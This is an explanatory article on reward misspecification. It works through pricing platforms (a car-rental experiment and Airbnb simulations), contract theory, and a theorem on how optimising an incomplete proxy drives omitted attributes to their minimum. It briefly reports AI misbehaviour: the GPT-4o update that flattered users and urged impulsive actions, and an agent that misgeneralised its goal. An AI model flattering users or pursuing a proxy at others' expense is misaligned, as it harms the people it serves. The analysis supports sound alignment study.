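# How reward functions miss what other economic agents want, and what can be done about it

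## Reward functions, learned policies and the agents they affect

A reward function is a formula that gives a number to each outcome a computer system might bring about, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Engineers use reward functions to train systems that make decisions, and some of those decisions concern other people's money, such as rental prices, tax rates, auction rules and offers in a negotiation. The right reward function then depends partly on what sellers, taxpayers, bidders and customers want. The person or organisation that designs the function rarely knows all of this and could not write it all down. The resulting mismatch is called reward misspecification. It can be between the reward a system has and the one its designer intended, or between the rewards the designer assumed other people have and the ones they do have.

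### Reward, policy and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system with numerical rewards. The system tries actions, receives a number for each, and training shifts it towards the actions that brought higher numbers. Animal trainers have used the same idea for thousands of years, as ACM (2025) noted when it gave Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton the Turing Award for laying the foundations of the field. Engineers have applied the method to internet advertising, supply chains and chatbots, among many other things.

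Training changes the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions. For every situation the system can be in, the policy gives either an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of possible states, a list of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for what happens. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

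*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A robot in a corridor of three cells can step left or right. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The only reward is 1, for entering the right-hand cell, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9. If V is the value of stepping right from the middle cell, then V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, because the robot gets the reward with probability 0.8 and otherwise faces the same problem one step later. This gives V of about 0.98. The same method gives about 0.86 for the left-hand cell. The best policy is to step right from either cell.

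All of the robot's behaviour follows from the decision to put the reward of 1 on the right-hand cell. Had the designer put it at the other end, the same arithmetic would have sent the robot just as efficiently to the wrong place. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a paper about inferring a designer's aims from the reward the designer wrote, makes the general point that the mathematics defines the best behaviour for a given reward but does not specify where the reward comes from.

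### A price, and a cost the platform cannot see

Suppose a platform rents out cars for their owners. It sets the price p of a rental, and customers make 100 − p rentals, so a price of 40 brings 60 rentals and a price of 80 brings 20. Each rental costs the car's owner 30, but the platform cannot see that cost. A learning system will choose p, and someone has to give it a reward function.

The example simplifies a real market. *The Limits of Centralized Pricing in Online Marketplaces* (Filippas, Jagabathula and Sundararajan, 2021) studies a platform for short vehicle rentals that built a pricing system to optimise revenue. Owners bore some costs that grow with use, such as depreciation, and others that come with every booking, such as answering the renter's questions and cleaning the car. These costs differ a good deal between owners and over time, whereas the example uses a single figure of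 30.

Even so, the toy version shows how much the ranking of prices depends on the formula. At a price of 40, the rentals bring in 2,400 and cost the owners 1,800, which leaves 600. At a price of 80, they bring in 1,600 and cost 600, which leaves 1,000. A system that scores revenue ranks 40 above 80, but subtracting the owners' costs reverses the ranking.

### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward scores outcomes as the designer intends, whether or not anyone could write it down. The proxy reward is the scoring the system has. *Inverse Reward Design* uses both terms, as does *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which models the true reward as the designer's preferences over outcomes and takes these to be too complex to codify exactly. The system therefore optimises an approximation. If the car platform's designer wants rentals to leave people better off after all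 costs, but writes "revenue" because the database records it, revenue is the proxy.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true reward. Within limits, this is a sensible test, because a proxy that doubled every true score would give the wrong numbers but lead to the same choices.

A proxy that ranks every outcome correctly can still produce the wrong policy, though, because most actions have uncertain results, and choosing between them depends on how far apart the rewards are as well as their order. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 8 and 10, and the proxy scores them in the same order, as 0, 2 and 10. The system can have the middle outcome for certain or a coin toss between the best and the worst. The certain outcome has the higher true reward, 8 against an average of 5 for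 the toss, but a system that maximizes the proxy will choose the toss, because its average score is 5 and the certain outcome scores only 2.

### Utility and best response

The people these systems affect have preferences of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines an economic agent as an entity with preferences. Economists describe those preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent ranks higher. In the simplest version, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 describe a person's ranking of three outcomes exactly as well as 7,326, 12.6 and minus 1,000,000. When outcomes depend on chance, economists need a version in which the sizes of the numbers matter too, as the coin toss illustrates.

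Since the economist Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, many theorists have used "utility" to mean whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to bring about, which need not be a feeling. A firm, a bee or a program can therefore have a utility function, as a person can. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) report experiments in which the choices of large language models fit the textbook account of an economic agent. They also report that some researchers dispute whether those models have stable preferences.

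Mathematically, a utility function and a reward function are the same sort of object, but they differ in origin. The designer writes the system's reward function, whereas a car owner's utility function exists before the platform does, and the designer has to discover it.

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the most utility, given what everyone else is doing. Garrido-Merchán summarizes this as "Do the best you can, others held fixed". At a price of 40, an owner whose cost is 30 earns 10 per rental, so the best response is to keep the car listed. At a price of 20, the same owner loses 10 per rental, so the best response is to take the car off the platform. The platform commits to a price first, and the owners then respond to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the platform as the leader.

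The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. To kick the rock, someone need only consider physical factors such as its mass and the slope. Kicking the person is harder because they may see the kick coming and step aside or kick back. Much of the trouble with automated pricing and taxation comes from designers who didn't account for how people would respond, or who tried to and misjudged it.

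### Leaving something out, and misjudging other people

A reward function can fail because its designer left something out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. Her reward covers the terrain she expects, which is lawns and dirt paths. The robot then meets lava. Its terrain classifier produces a meaningless reading, so the reward for crossing is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in. Alice would have ruled out lava if she had thought of it.

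A reward function can also omit the interests of people the system should serve. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this behavior as unintended. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to company statements in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, and OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. The ratings recorded whether users liked an answer when they read it, but did not measure whether it did them any good later.

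A system can also go wrong when its reward is exactly what its designer intended, if the designer is mistaken about what others want. In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023) give the example of a policymaker who sets a tax to maximise social welfare. Taxpayers respond by deciding whether to work and whether to report their income. Training takes place in a simulation that uses estimates of the taxpayers' rewards, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate. If real taxpayers care more about free time than the simulated ones did, more of them will choose not to work than the policymaker expected, even at a tax rate that looked good in training.

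The car platform can fail in the same way. Suppose its designer wants as many completed rentals as possible and the reward counts exactly that, but training used simulated owners who accept any price above zero. The system might then learn to charge 20, which would produce 80 rentals if real owners behaved like the simulated ones. If the real owners have a cost of 30, they withdraw their cars and no rentals take place.

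The main reason to distinguish these two errors is that they need different fixes. Correct information about owners would fix the failure just described, because the system would raise the price to a little over 30, where owners stay. But suppose the designer had also wanted owners to earn a decent return and had left that out of the reward. With the same information, the system would keep owners on the platform while they made almost nothing from each rental. When a system's reward omits people's interests, better information about what they will tolerate can help it take advantage of them more precisely.

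In practice, the errors often have the same cause. The tax policymaker's measure of welfare presumably depends on what taxpayers value, so one bad estimate of their utilities can distort both the predicted response to a tax and the tax's score. The owners' hidden cost of 30 can also cause both kinds of error.

An agent can sometimes benefit from misjudging others. In *When the Correct Model Fails*, Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025) analysed a game between a leader and one follower in which the leader revises its belief about the follower partway through. They proved that a leader who starts with a wrong belief can end with a lower total cost than one who knew the truth from the start, and their simulations of collision avoidance produced a non-trivial number of such cases.

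### Wrong facts and unwelcome aims

Some failures look like these but have other causes. Suppose the platform forecasts 100 − p rentals at a price of p, but the forecast is based on a holiday season and actual demand is only 80 − p. At a price of 40, the platform gets 40 rentals instead of the 60 it expected. Its reward and its view of the owners may both be right. The error is in the demand forecast, and newer data would correct it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, classify such failures as mistakes. Their example is a system running a power grid that burns out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most of these cases.

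Customers are economic agents too, and demand depends on what they want, so there is no sharp border between demand and the behavior of other agents. A seller with a great many small customers can usually treat demand as a passive feature of the world, since no single customer is large enough to bargain or hold out. But once customers work out how the prices move and start waiting for a discount, a forecast from past sales is no longer enough, and the designer has to account for their objectives.

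Training can also produce the wrong policy when the reward is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from a faulty proxy. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent passed it by and went to the old spot. The reward was for collecting the coin, but going to that spot had earned the same reward during training.

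A designer may also know what others want and pursue something else. A platform that takes a percentage of each rental has an incentive to maximise revenue, and Filippas and colleagues observe that Airbnb's percentage fee gives it the same incentive, potentially at its hosts' expense. If the car platform's designer knows about the cost of 30 and has chosen to maximise revenue anyway, the proxy reward matches the true reward, and the owners' grievance is with the designer's aim.

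Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, define misalignment more broadly, as a difference between a system's reward and what the relevant humans value, who include users and others affected as well as the designer. By that definition, the revenue-seeking platform is misaligned even if its reward was chosen deliberately. The broader definition has the advantage of keeping attention on the owners. But it sets a standard that no reward can fully meet since, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say, any way of adding up many people's welfare requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and somebody's values will lose out. It also applies the same term to oversights and policy decisions, although a designer will want to correct an oversight and may not want to change a decision.

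An outsider cannot tell from the formula alone which of the two has happened, because "maximise revenue" is the same formula in both cases. The designer's response on learning of the effects is better evidence. OpenAI, for example, began to withdraw its flattering update three days after releasing it.

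## Why designers leave out other agents' objectives, and what pricing platforms show

Reward misspecification resembles a problem that lawyers and economists know from contracts. People routinely sign agreements that don't cover events that matter a great deal to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. The comparison helps explain how a competent designer can specify "revenue" as the reward while knowing that owners have costs.

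### Rewards as incomplete contracts

An employer who could foresee everything would write what economists call a complete contingent contract, which sets the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. A worker who cared only about pay would then do exactly what the employer wanted. Real contracts are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It has no terms for what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

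People drafting an agreement sometimes leave out what happens in a hurricane because they did not think of it. The engineer whose robot encountered lava left lava out of the reward function for the same reason, and a platform designer who has never rented out a car may not think of the time an owner spends cleaning it.

In other cases the drafters know about a gap but leave it, because working out what a rare or minor contingency is worth and writing it down may take more effort than it justifies. A platform could survey its owners, model depreciation for every type of car and update both each month. But if the owners' costs were only a few percent of the price, it could reasonably decide not to.

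Contracts also leave out whatever a court could not verify. An employer may care whether a worker is kind to customers, but a clause requiring kindness is of little use if nobody can prove a breach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to rewards that no known technique can implement. A simple example is a loss that appears in no database. The platform can record how far a car went and what the customer paid, but not what the owner's Saturday morning was worth.

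Parties to a contract leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later, and they plan to renegotiate or leave the matter to a judge. Designers do something similar when they release a system with a rough reward and intend to revise it. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note, whether to do this depends on how much harm the system might do before the revision. On a car rental platform, some of that harm is hard to undo, since an owner who has left in frustration may have sold the car by the time the formula improves.

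They conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", though they accept that some cases are plain design errors. The conclusion is most convincing for things that the designer cannot measure. Testing can reveal situations the designer did not foresee, and better tools can make specification easier, but the designer cannot learn a number that only the owner knows by drafting the reward more carefully.

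Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a limit of this comparison. A human worker has interests before signing a contract, so the contract has to give the worker a reason to serve the employer. A machine's objective comes from its designer, so in principle there is no conflict to overcome, though in practice there is one once the written reward differs from the intended one. A pricing platform involves both kinds of agent, because it has software as well as owners who can leave. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the contract account to language models, treating a user's prompt as the offer of a contract that is bound to be incomplete.

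### Costs that only the owner knows

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could not replace a price system, because the knowledge they would need is scattered among the people they plan for. Filippas and colleagues apply this argument to platforms, because owners' costs are private, varied and changeable. Their example is an owner who suddenly has more use for the car because their parents are visiting for the weekend. A survey taken the month before would have missed this. Similarly, a seller of advertising space does not know what a click is worth to each bidder.

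The platform, however, sees bookings across the whole market and can tell that a holiday weekend is filling up before any single owner notices. Neither side has all the information it needs to set a good price. A theoretical paper, *Pricing Control and Regulation on Online Service Platforms*, finds that neither platform pricing nor pricing by individual sellers is always better for a platform that earns its revenue from commissions. Sellers can fit prices to their costs, but without oversight, competition among them may push prices too low or leave them too high.

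The car platform from the previous section shows how the missing knowledge affects a price. Customers make 100 − p rentals at a price of p, so revenue is p × (100 − p). Revenue peaks at a price of 50, where 100 − 2p = 0. Customers then make 50 rentals, which bring in 2,500. Each rental costs the owners 30, or 1,500 in total, so they keep 1,000.

The owners' profit is (p − 30) × (100 − p), which peaks where 130 − 2p = 0, at a price of 65. At that price there are 35 rentals and revenue is 2,275. Costs fall to 1,050, leaving the owners a profit of 1,225. A system that maximises revenue therefore charges 15 less than the price that is best for the owners, which lowers their profit by 225.

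The same algebra works for any cost c below 100. The owners' best price is 50 + c/2, and charging 50 instead reduces their profit by c²/4. If c is 6, they lose only 9. Because this reduction grows with the square of the cost, leaving out a small cost does almost no damage, but leaving out a large one can make the owners lose money on every rental.

The right price also depends on customers, who gain the difference between what a rental is worth to them and what they pay. If the demand formula reflects what rentals are worth to them, their gains total 1,250 at a price of 50 and 612.50 at 65. Adding the owners' profit gives 2,250 at 50 and 1,837.50 at 65. A designer who counted owners and customers equally should therefore prefer 50, even though the formula that produced it ignored the owners' costs. Replacing revenue with owner profit would help the owners but hurt the customers more.

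A single price also works poorly when owners have different costs. Suppose three owners have costs of 10, 30 and 60, and each faces the demand just described. At a price of 50, the owner with a cost of 60 loses 10 on every rental and leaves. The table compares this fixed price with two alternatives. The platform could propose 50 and let owners raise or lower it by up to 30 percent, or it could let owners choose their prices freely.

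| Arrangement | Prices for the three owners | Total revenue | Total owner profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform fixes the price at 50 | 50, 50, owner leaves | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Platform proposes 50, owners adjust by up to 30% | 55, 65, 65 | 7,025 | 3,425 |
| Owners choose freely | 55, 65, 80 | 6,350 | 3,650 |

Even a platform that cared only about revenue would choose the adjustable price here. The owner with the highest cost stays, but the limit keeps the price at 65 instead of the 80 that owner would have preferred. The arithmetic assumes that owners know their best price, and many real owners do not.

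### The vehicle-rental experiment

Filippas and colleagues studied a car-rental platform that tried all three arrangements. The platform took a percentage of what renters paid. About 65 percent of its cars were rented for less than 30 percent of the time they were available, and the platform suspected that poor pricing was the reason. About 70 percent of owners changed their price at most once a month. The platform's revenue-optimising system combined owners' past prices with data on supply and demand across the market.

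The experiment covered 1,218 owners in one of the platform's largest markets and lasted about two months. The platform randomly assigned each owner to one of three groups. Each owner had a 73 percent chance of continuing to set prices as before, a 13.5 percent chance of losing all control of prices, and a 13.5 percent chance of receiving the platform's price with a slider that could move it up or down by as much as 30 percent.

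The figures below come from the 2021 working paper. Filippas and colleagues published the study in *Management Science* in 2023, and the article's abstract reports effects in the same directions but gives no percentages. The working paper's introduction describes exit as "30.5% higher" under full platform pricing, which would mean a rise from 8.9 percent of owners to 11.6 percent. But the regression results show a rise of 30.5 percentage points, to 39.4 percent.

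| Outcome | Owners set prices | Platform sets prices | Platform sets prices, owners adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who left | 8.9% | 39.4% | 23.9% |
| Time cars were available | 61.2% | 42.3% | 49.0% |
| Bookings cancelled by owners | 17.1% | 36.9% | 29.7% |
| Revenue | baseline | +53.2% | +51.4% |
| Hours rented | baseline | +135% | +100% |
| Revenue per hour rented | baseline | −26.2% | −12.9% |
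| Revenue per mile | baseline | −36.1% | −23.3% |
| Revenue per booking | baseline | −15.0% | −2.5% |

The exit, availability and cancellation rows cover all owners in the experiment. The revenue and hours rows cover only owners who stayed, and their percentages compare these owners with those who set their own prices and also stayed. The 2.5 percent fall in revenue per booking is too small to distinguish from zero.

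The system raised revenue by half, as it was rewarded for doing, yet almost four in ten owners under full platform pricing left within two months. The additional revenue per additional hour helps explain why. Owners under full platform pricing earned about $447 more than those who set their own prices, but rented out their cars for about 189 more hours. They therefore earned $2.37 for each additional hour, whereas owners who set their own prices averaged about $6 an hour. With the slider, each additional hour brought in about $3.09. Owners whose car and time cost more per additional hour than they earned from it would have been better off setting their own prices.

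Filippas and colleagues could not observe costs directly, so they used revenue per mile as a rough guide to wear on the car and revenue per booking as a guide to the work of handling renters. Both fell further under full platform pricing than with the slider, which fits the pattern of exits. But a typical owner was probably still covering fuel and depreciation, because revenue per mile never fell below $0.30 on any rental, and an outside study had put the median running cost of a car at about that level. The owners who lost out must have had higher running costs or put a substantial value on their time.

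The owners may also have resented losing control. Filippas and colleagues tested this by comparing newer owners with the rest, expecting those who had long set their own prices to react more strongly. The two groups responded similarly, so the researchers concluded that costs mattered more. This is fairly weak evidence, since a newcomer can dislike losing control as much as anyone. In a later survey, 78 percent of respondents under full platform pricing said they preferred setting their own prices, compared with 48 percent of those with the slider. But only about 31 percent of the owners replied, and their answers don't show whether the reason was money or pride.

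The rows on availability and cancellations partly repeat the row on exit, because the calculation set the cancellation rate at 100 percent for owners after they left, and the availability figures include those owners too. Among owners who stayed, availability fell by about 7 percentage points with or without the slider. Their cancellations rose by 6.9 points under full platform pricing and by 1.5 points with the slider, and the smaller rise could easily be chance. The slider's clearest benefit was keeping owners on the platform, at almost no cost in revenue.

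By the end of the experiment, 41.8 percent of the owners with a slider had raised the platform's price, 3.6 percent had lowered it, and 54.6 percent had left it alone. Filippas and colleagues read this as evidence that owners' costs vary widely and that the platform's price suited at least some of them. Costs do vary, but owners who left the price alone were not necessarily content with it. Most owners had rarely changed their prices even when they had full control, so some of the 54.6 percent may have been as inattentive as before.

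### From the experiment to the whole market

The platform had planned to take full control of prices. After seeing the results, it introduced the adjustable version across the market instead.

Nobody could safely predict the market-wide effect from the experiment, because the groups competed with each other. When the platform cut the price of one car, some of that car's new customers would otherwise have rented from an owner in the comparison group. Each of these rentals was a gain for one group and a loss for the other, and both widened the measured difference. Once every car is cheaper, owners can no longer take customers from neighbours who charge the old price.

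Interference of this kind can be large. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of randomising a pricing experiment on Airbnb, by individual listing and by cluster of listings. They estimated that interference accounted for 32.6 percent of the effect measured when listings were randomised individually.

To estimate the effect on the vehicle market, Filippas and colleagues compared the weeks before and after the change with the same weeks a year earlier. Revenue rose by 11.8 to 19.5 percent and hours rented by 27 to 53 percent, depending on how many weeks they included. The shortest comparison gave the lowest revenue estimate, which was not statistically significant. Because the comparison was not randomised, it relies on the earlier year being a fair guide to what would have happened without the change.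 The gains are much smaller than the 51.4 and 100 percent in the experiment. Interference probably explains much of the shortfall. Owners' price adjustments explain little of it, because their prices averaged 3 to 6 percent above the platform's over the following year and a half.

All of this evidence comes from one platform and one pricing system, which lowered prices. Owners might have reacted less to a system that raised them. Filippas and colleagues expect similar results wherever sellers have varied, hidden costs and can withdraw, and they name Airbnb and the ride-hailing company Uber as likely cases. This is reasonable, but the size of the reaction could be very different where sellers have fewer alternatives.

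### Estimated costs and simulated prices on Airbnb

Airbnb has offered hosts an optional pricing algorithm, Smart Pricing, since 2015. According to a paper by Airbnb staff, it looks for the price that maximises each listing's revenue. Huang (2021), in *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies*, asked what would happen if Airbnb made such an algorithm compulsory. Huang estimated a model of guests and hosts from public data on 18,054 San Francisco listings, then simulated different rules rather than running an experiment.

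Hosts in the data are not very good at pricing. The median listing used only four different prices over a year of nights, even though demand in San Francisco varies a lot by season and day of the week. In the model, about half of hosts find it too hard to work out how a price should change as a date approaches. Another 35 percent or so could do it but find the adjustments too laborious. Only about 15 percent set prices that respond fully to the market.

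Huang estimated the cost of hosting a guest for one more night at $37 for the median listing (the results section gives $38), compared with a median price of $150. For a quarter of listings, the cost was above $64. These costs would include cleaning, messages to guests and wear on the property. Huang inferred them from the prices hosts charged, without observing them directly, by assuming that hosts were trying to maximise profit within the limits just described. If some hosts simply ask too much, the cost estimates will include part of that error.

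The table compares three simulated outcomes, using the market as it was from May 2015 to December 2017 as the starting point.

| Simulated outcome | Hosts set prices, with their usual difficulties | Platform enforces revenue-maximising prices | Host sets the level, platform sets the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median price in the last month before a stay | $134 | $99 | $118 |
| Median occupancy | 73% | 90% | 79% |
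| Median host profit per quarter | $2,350 | $2,160 | $2,420 |
| Hosts who remain | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Platform revenue | $2.36m | $2.40m | $2.42m |

Compulsory revenue-maximising prices fill the rooms, but they make 56 percent of hosts worse off. A quarter of hosts lose at least 19 percent of their profit, and 8 percent would do better to leave the platform. Huang's measure of guests' welfare rises by 47 percent because prices are much lower. As in the car example, a reward that leaves out sellers' costs can be very good for buyers.

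In the design in the last column, the host needs to know only what a night's work is worth, and the platform does the forecasting. The host chooses one base price for the quarter, and the platform publishes a schedule that adjusts each night's price for the season and how close the date is. If the host chooses $100 and the schedule adds 20 percent for a holiday, a guest pays $120 for that night. If the schedule takes 30 percent off an unsold night close to the date, the guest pays $70.

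In the simulation, 62 percent of hosts gain from this design and 9 percent lose, and guests' welfare rises by about 18 percent. Platform revenue is $20,000 higher, on $2.4 million, than when the platform controls prices completely. A different model might reverse so small a difference, but the result suggests that Airbnb would give up little revenue by letting hosts choose the level. Giving hosts a better tool for changing prices, but leaving the decisions to them, achieves much less because many hosts still don't know what to do with it.

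Huang's design and the vehicle platform's slider both give the owner one simple decision. The slider lets the owner change the price by at most 30 percent, so an owner with very high costs may still leave. Huang's design has no such limit. But the slider starts from a price the platform recommends, so an owner who does nothing still has a workable price.

Huang's simulated market, like the vehicle-rental experiment, shows lower prices, fuller use and some sellers leaving. The exit is much smaller in the simulation, at 8 percent of hosts compared with 30.5 percentage points of car owners. The two markets differ in many ways, so the gap has no single explanation. But hosts in the model leave only when they would lose money, whereas real owners can also leave because they are angry, a possibility Huang raises for the car owners. So a simulation of this sort may understate how many people a pricing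 system will drive away.

### Mistakes, and fees tied to revenue

These results fit two explanations for why a platform maximises revenue. It may be unable to see sellers' costs, or its percentage fee may give it little reason to care about them.

In the running example, the fee matters even when the platform knows what each rental costs the owners. If the platform takes 10 percent of revenue, it earns 250 at a price of 50 and 227.50 at a price of 65. After the fee and their cost of 30 per rental, the owners keep 750 at the lower price and 997.50 at the higher one. Moving to 65 would cost the platform 22.50 and bring the owners 247.50, but a platform that looked only at its own income would stay at 50. Knowing the owners' costs would not change its choice unless it also learned that owners were about to leave.

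The vehicle platform's conduct gives some evidence about which account applies. Filippas and colleagues report that the platform cared most about owners leaving, and that it included enough owners in the experiment to detect a change of 5 percentage points in the exit rate. It had evidently considered that owners might leave, but it misjudged how many would, and it dropped its plan when it found out. Its percentage fee gave it the same incentive before and after the experiment, so what it learned about the owners best explains the change of plan. Still, such a platform would naturally maximise revenue, and the fee would have kept some gap between its best price and the owners' even if it had known every owner's costs.

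Airbnb is harder to judge. In Huang's simulations, its revenue varies by less than 3 percent across the different rules, while some hosts' profits change by much more. Airbnb could therefore neglect hosts without being hostile to them, because it has little to gain by fixing the problem and hosts who dislike Smart Pricing can switch it off.

Changing the fee would address the incentive directly. A percentage of the owners' profit would give the platform a reason to set the price that owners want, but the platform would have to know their costs, and not knowing them was the original problem. A fixed fee per rental would be worse for owners, because the platform would then gain from maximizing the number of rentals at whatever price owners would tolerate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a standard result from contract theory that suggests a different approach. When only the agent knows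 what a project will cost, the principal can in effect sell the project to the agent for a lump sum and let the agent keep the proceeds. This works only if the agent has enough money and does not mind risk. On a rental platform, owners would pay a flat subscription, set prices themselves, and keep all the revenue.

Huang's findings show a drawback of this, since hosts who price badly would continue to do so. With a subscription, the owner would also bear the risk of an empty month. Tsoukalas argues in *Pricing control and marketplace design* that neither platform pricing nor seller pricing is best everywhere, and proposes changing the commission contract itself.

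The choice of whose revenue to maximise also matters. Hanazawa (2025), in *Welfare Effects of Self-Preferencing by a Platform*, used 2024 prices from Tokyo to simulate Airbnb switching from maximising each host's revenue to maximising its own total commission. Hanazawa assumes that Airbnb currently maximises each host's revenue, and that it uses revenue because it cannot observe hosts' costs. An algorithm with that target will cut one listing's price to attract guests from another. An algorithm that maximises total commission also counts what the other listing loses, so it has less reason to cut prices.

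In the simulation where hosts compete with hotels, Airbnb's commission rose by 37.7 percent on average, guests' welfare fell by about 5 percent, and hosts who used the algorithm earned 6.5 percent more. In a version without competition from hotels, the algorithm more than doubled those hosts' prices on average, and their earnings fell by 41 percent. These percentages deserve little weight, because Hanazawa had to guess which hosts used Smart Pricing from how their prices behaved, and because the model estimates a negative cost for the average host. That would mean hosts would pay to have guests, which Hanazawa acknowledges is counterintuitive. The reasoning about targets does not depend on these numbers, and it shows that two designers who both choose "revenue" as the target can push prices in opposite directions.

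Airbnb is now working on a successor, an AI pricing model that recommends a nightly price, which hosts accept with one tap. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, announced the model on an earnings call on August 6, 2026, and called pricing a growth lever "many multiples bigger" than the company's pay-later option, which covers more than a fifth of bookings. That is hard to reconcile with the platform's small gains in Huang's simulations, although those describe one city almost a decade ago. Rental Scale-Up's *Airbnb Is Building Its Own AI Pricing Model* (2026) lists hotel rates, Airbnb rates, local events and how far ahead guests book among the model's inputs, but not hosts' costs. Hosts can still account for their costs by declining the recommendation, but many may not, since more than half of the car owners with a slider never moved it.

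## What optimisation does to whatever the reward omits

On the rental platform, leaving out a small cost did little damage because the system set only one price, and that price was close to the right one. A system with more choices to make can keep giving up something its reward omits in exchange for slightly more of what the reward includes. The total loss can then be very large, even if the omission looked minor.

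### Attributes, a proxy and a limited budget

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this happens. Their model has a person and a robot, standing for any designer and any AI system. L numbers, called attributes, describe the state of the world, and the person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot go.

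The true reward depends on all L attributes, but the person can give the robot only a proxy that includes J of them, where J is less than L. The robot changes the world gradually, within the resource limit, to maximise the proxy reward. Changes in the omitted attributes don't themselves raise or lower that reward, so the robot has no reason to preserve them.

If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy reward, so the robot would not have settled.

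Optimising a reward that omits something may give a tolerable result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true reward is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.07 each. If the other two cannot go below zero, the total is 14.1, 29 percent below the best.

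### When the loss has no limit

The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute will eventually bring the true reward below a chosen level, however low. First, for every reward level, the set of feasible states whose true reward is at least that level must be compact. This means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum value. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete proxies let the robot keep returning to acceptable states.

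Suppose two attributes, x and y, share a budget of 10. The true reward is ln x + ln y, but the proxy includes only x. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as its input grows, and falls without limit as its input approaches zero.

| x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | about 0 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 9.999 | −4.6 |

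Optimising x raises the true reward up to (5, 5), so a designer who tested the system only that far would see no problem. Beyond that point the true reward falls. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 1 percent and lowers the true reward by 4.6. Every further tenfold cut in y lowers it by about another 2.3, for an ever smaller gain in x. If y had a floor of 1, the true reward would stop falling at 2.20.

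Omitting an attribute can lead to an unlimited loss even if the attribute has little weight in the true reward. If the true reward were ln x + 0.1 ln y, each tenfold cut in y would lower it by only 0.23, but it would still fall without limit as y approached zero.

The same omission would be harmless if the true reward were x + y instead. That reward equals 10 at every point where x and y use up the budget, so the robot can reduce y to zero without any loss, because x always makes up for y at the same rate. If y has no lower bound, the compactness condition fails, because x can grow without limit while y falls and the total stays at 10.

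Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's "sensitivity" as the gain in true reward from putting slightly more resources into it. In the logarithmic example, the sensitivity of y is 0.2 when y is 5 and 1,000 when y is 0.001. Unlimited loss is a danger when people care more and more about an attribute as it becomes scarce. On a rental platform, a customer saving a dollar might make up for an owner losing one, but nothing can make up for driving away nearly all the owners.

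### Holding the rest still, or changing the proxy

One remedy in the paper is to have the robot leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it found it. With a suitable proxy, every gain in proxy reward is then a gain in true reward. This is difficult because the robot must avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed for it. The remedy also helps only if there are spare resources. If x and y already use the whole budget of 10, x cannot rise while y is held fixed.

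Alternatively, the person can inspect the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because the robot might destroy a lot of y for a tiny gain in x between inspections. In the worst case, the person's best option is to switch the robot off immediately.

To get a better guarantee, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it sacrifices an attribute its proxy omits only to free resources for those the proxy includes. The person must also include the J attributes with the highest current sensitivity in the proxy. Any gain in proxy reward near the current state then raises the true reward. If the robot moves slowly enough to stay in that region between inspections, the person can choose a new proxy in the same way at each inspection.

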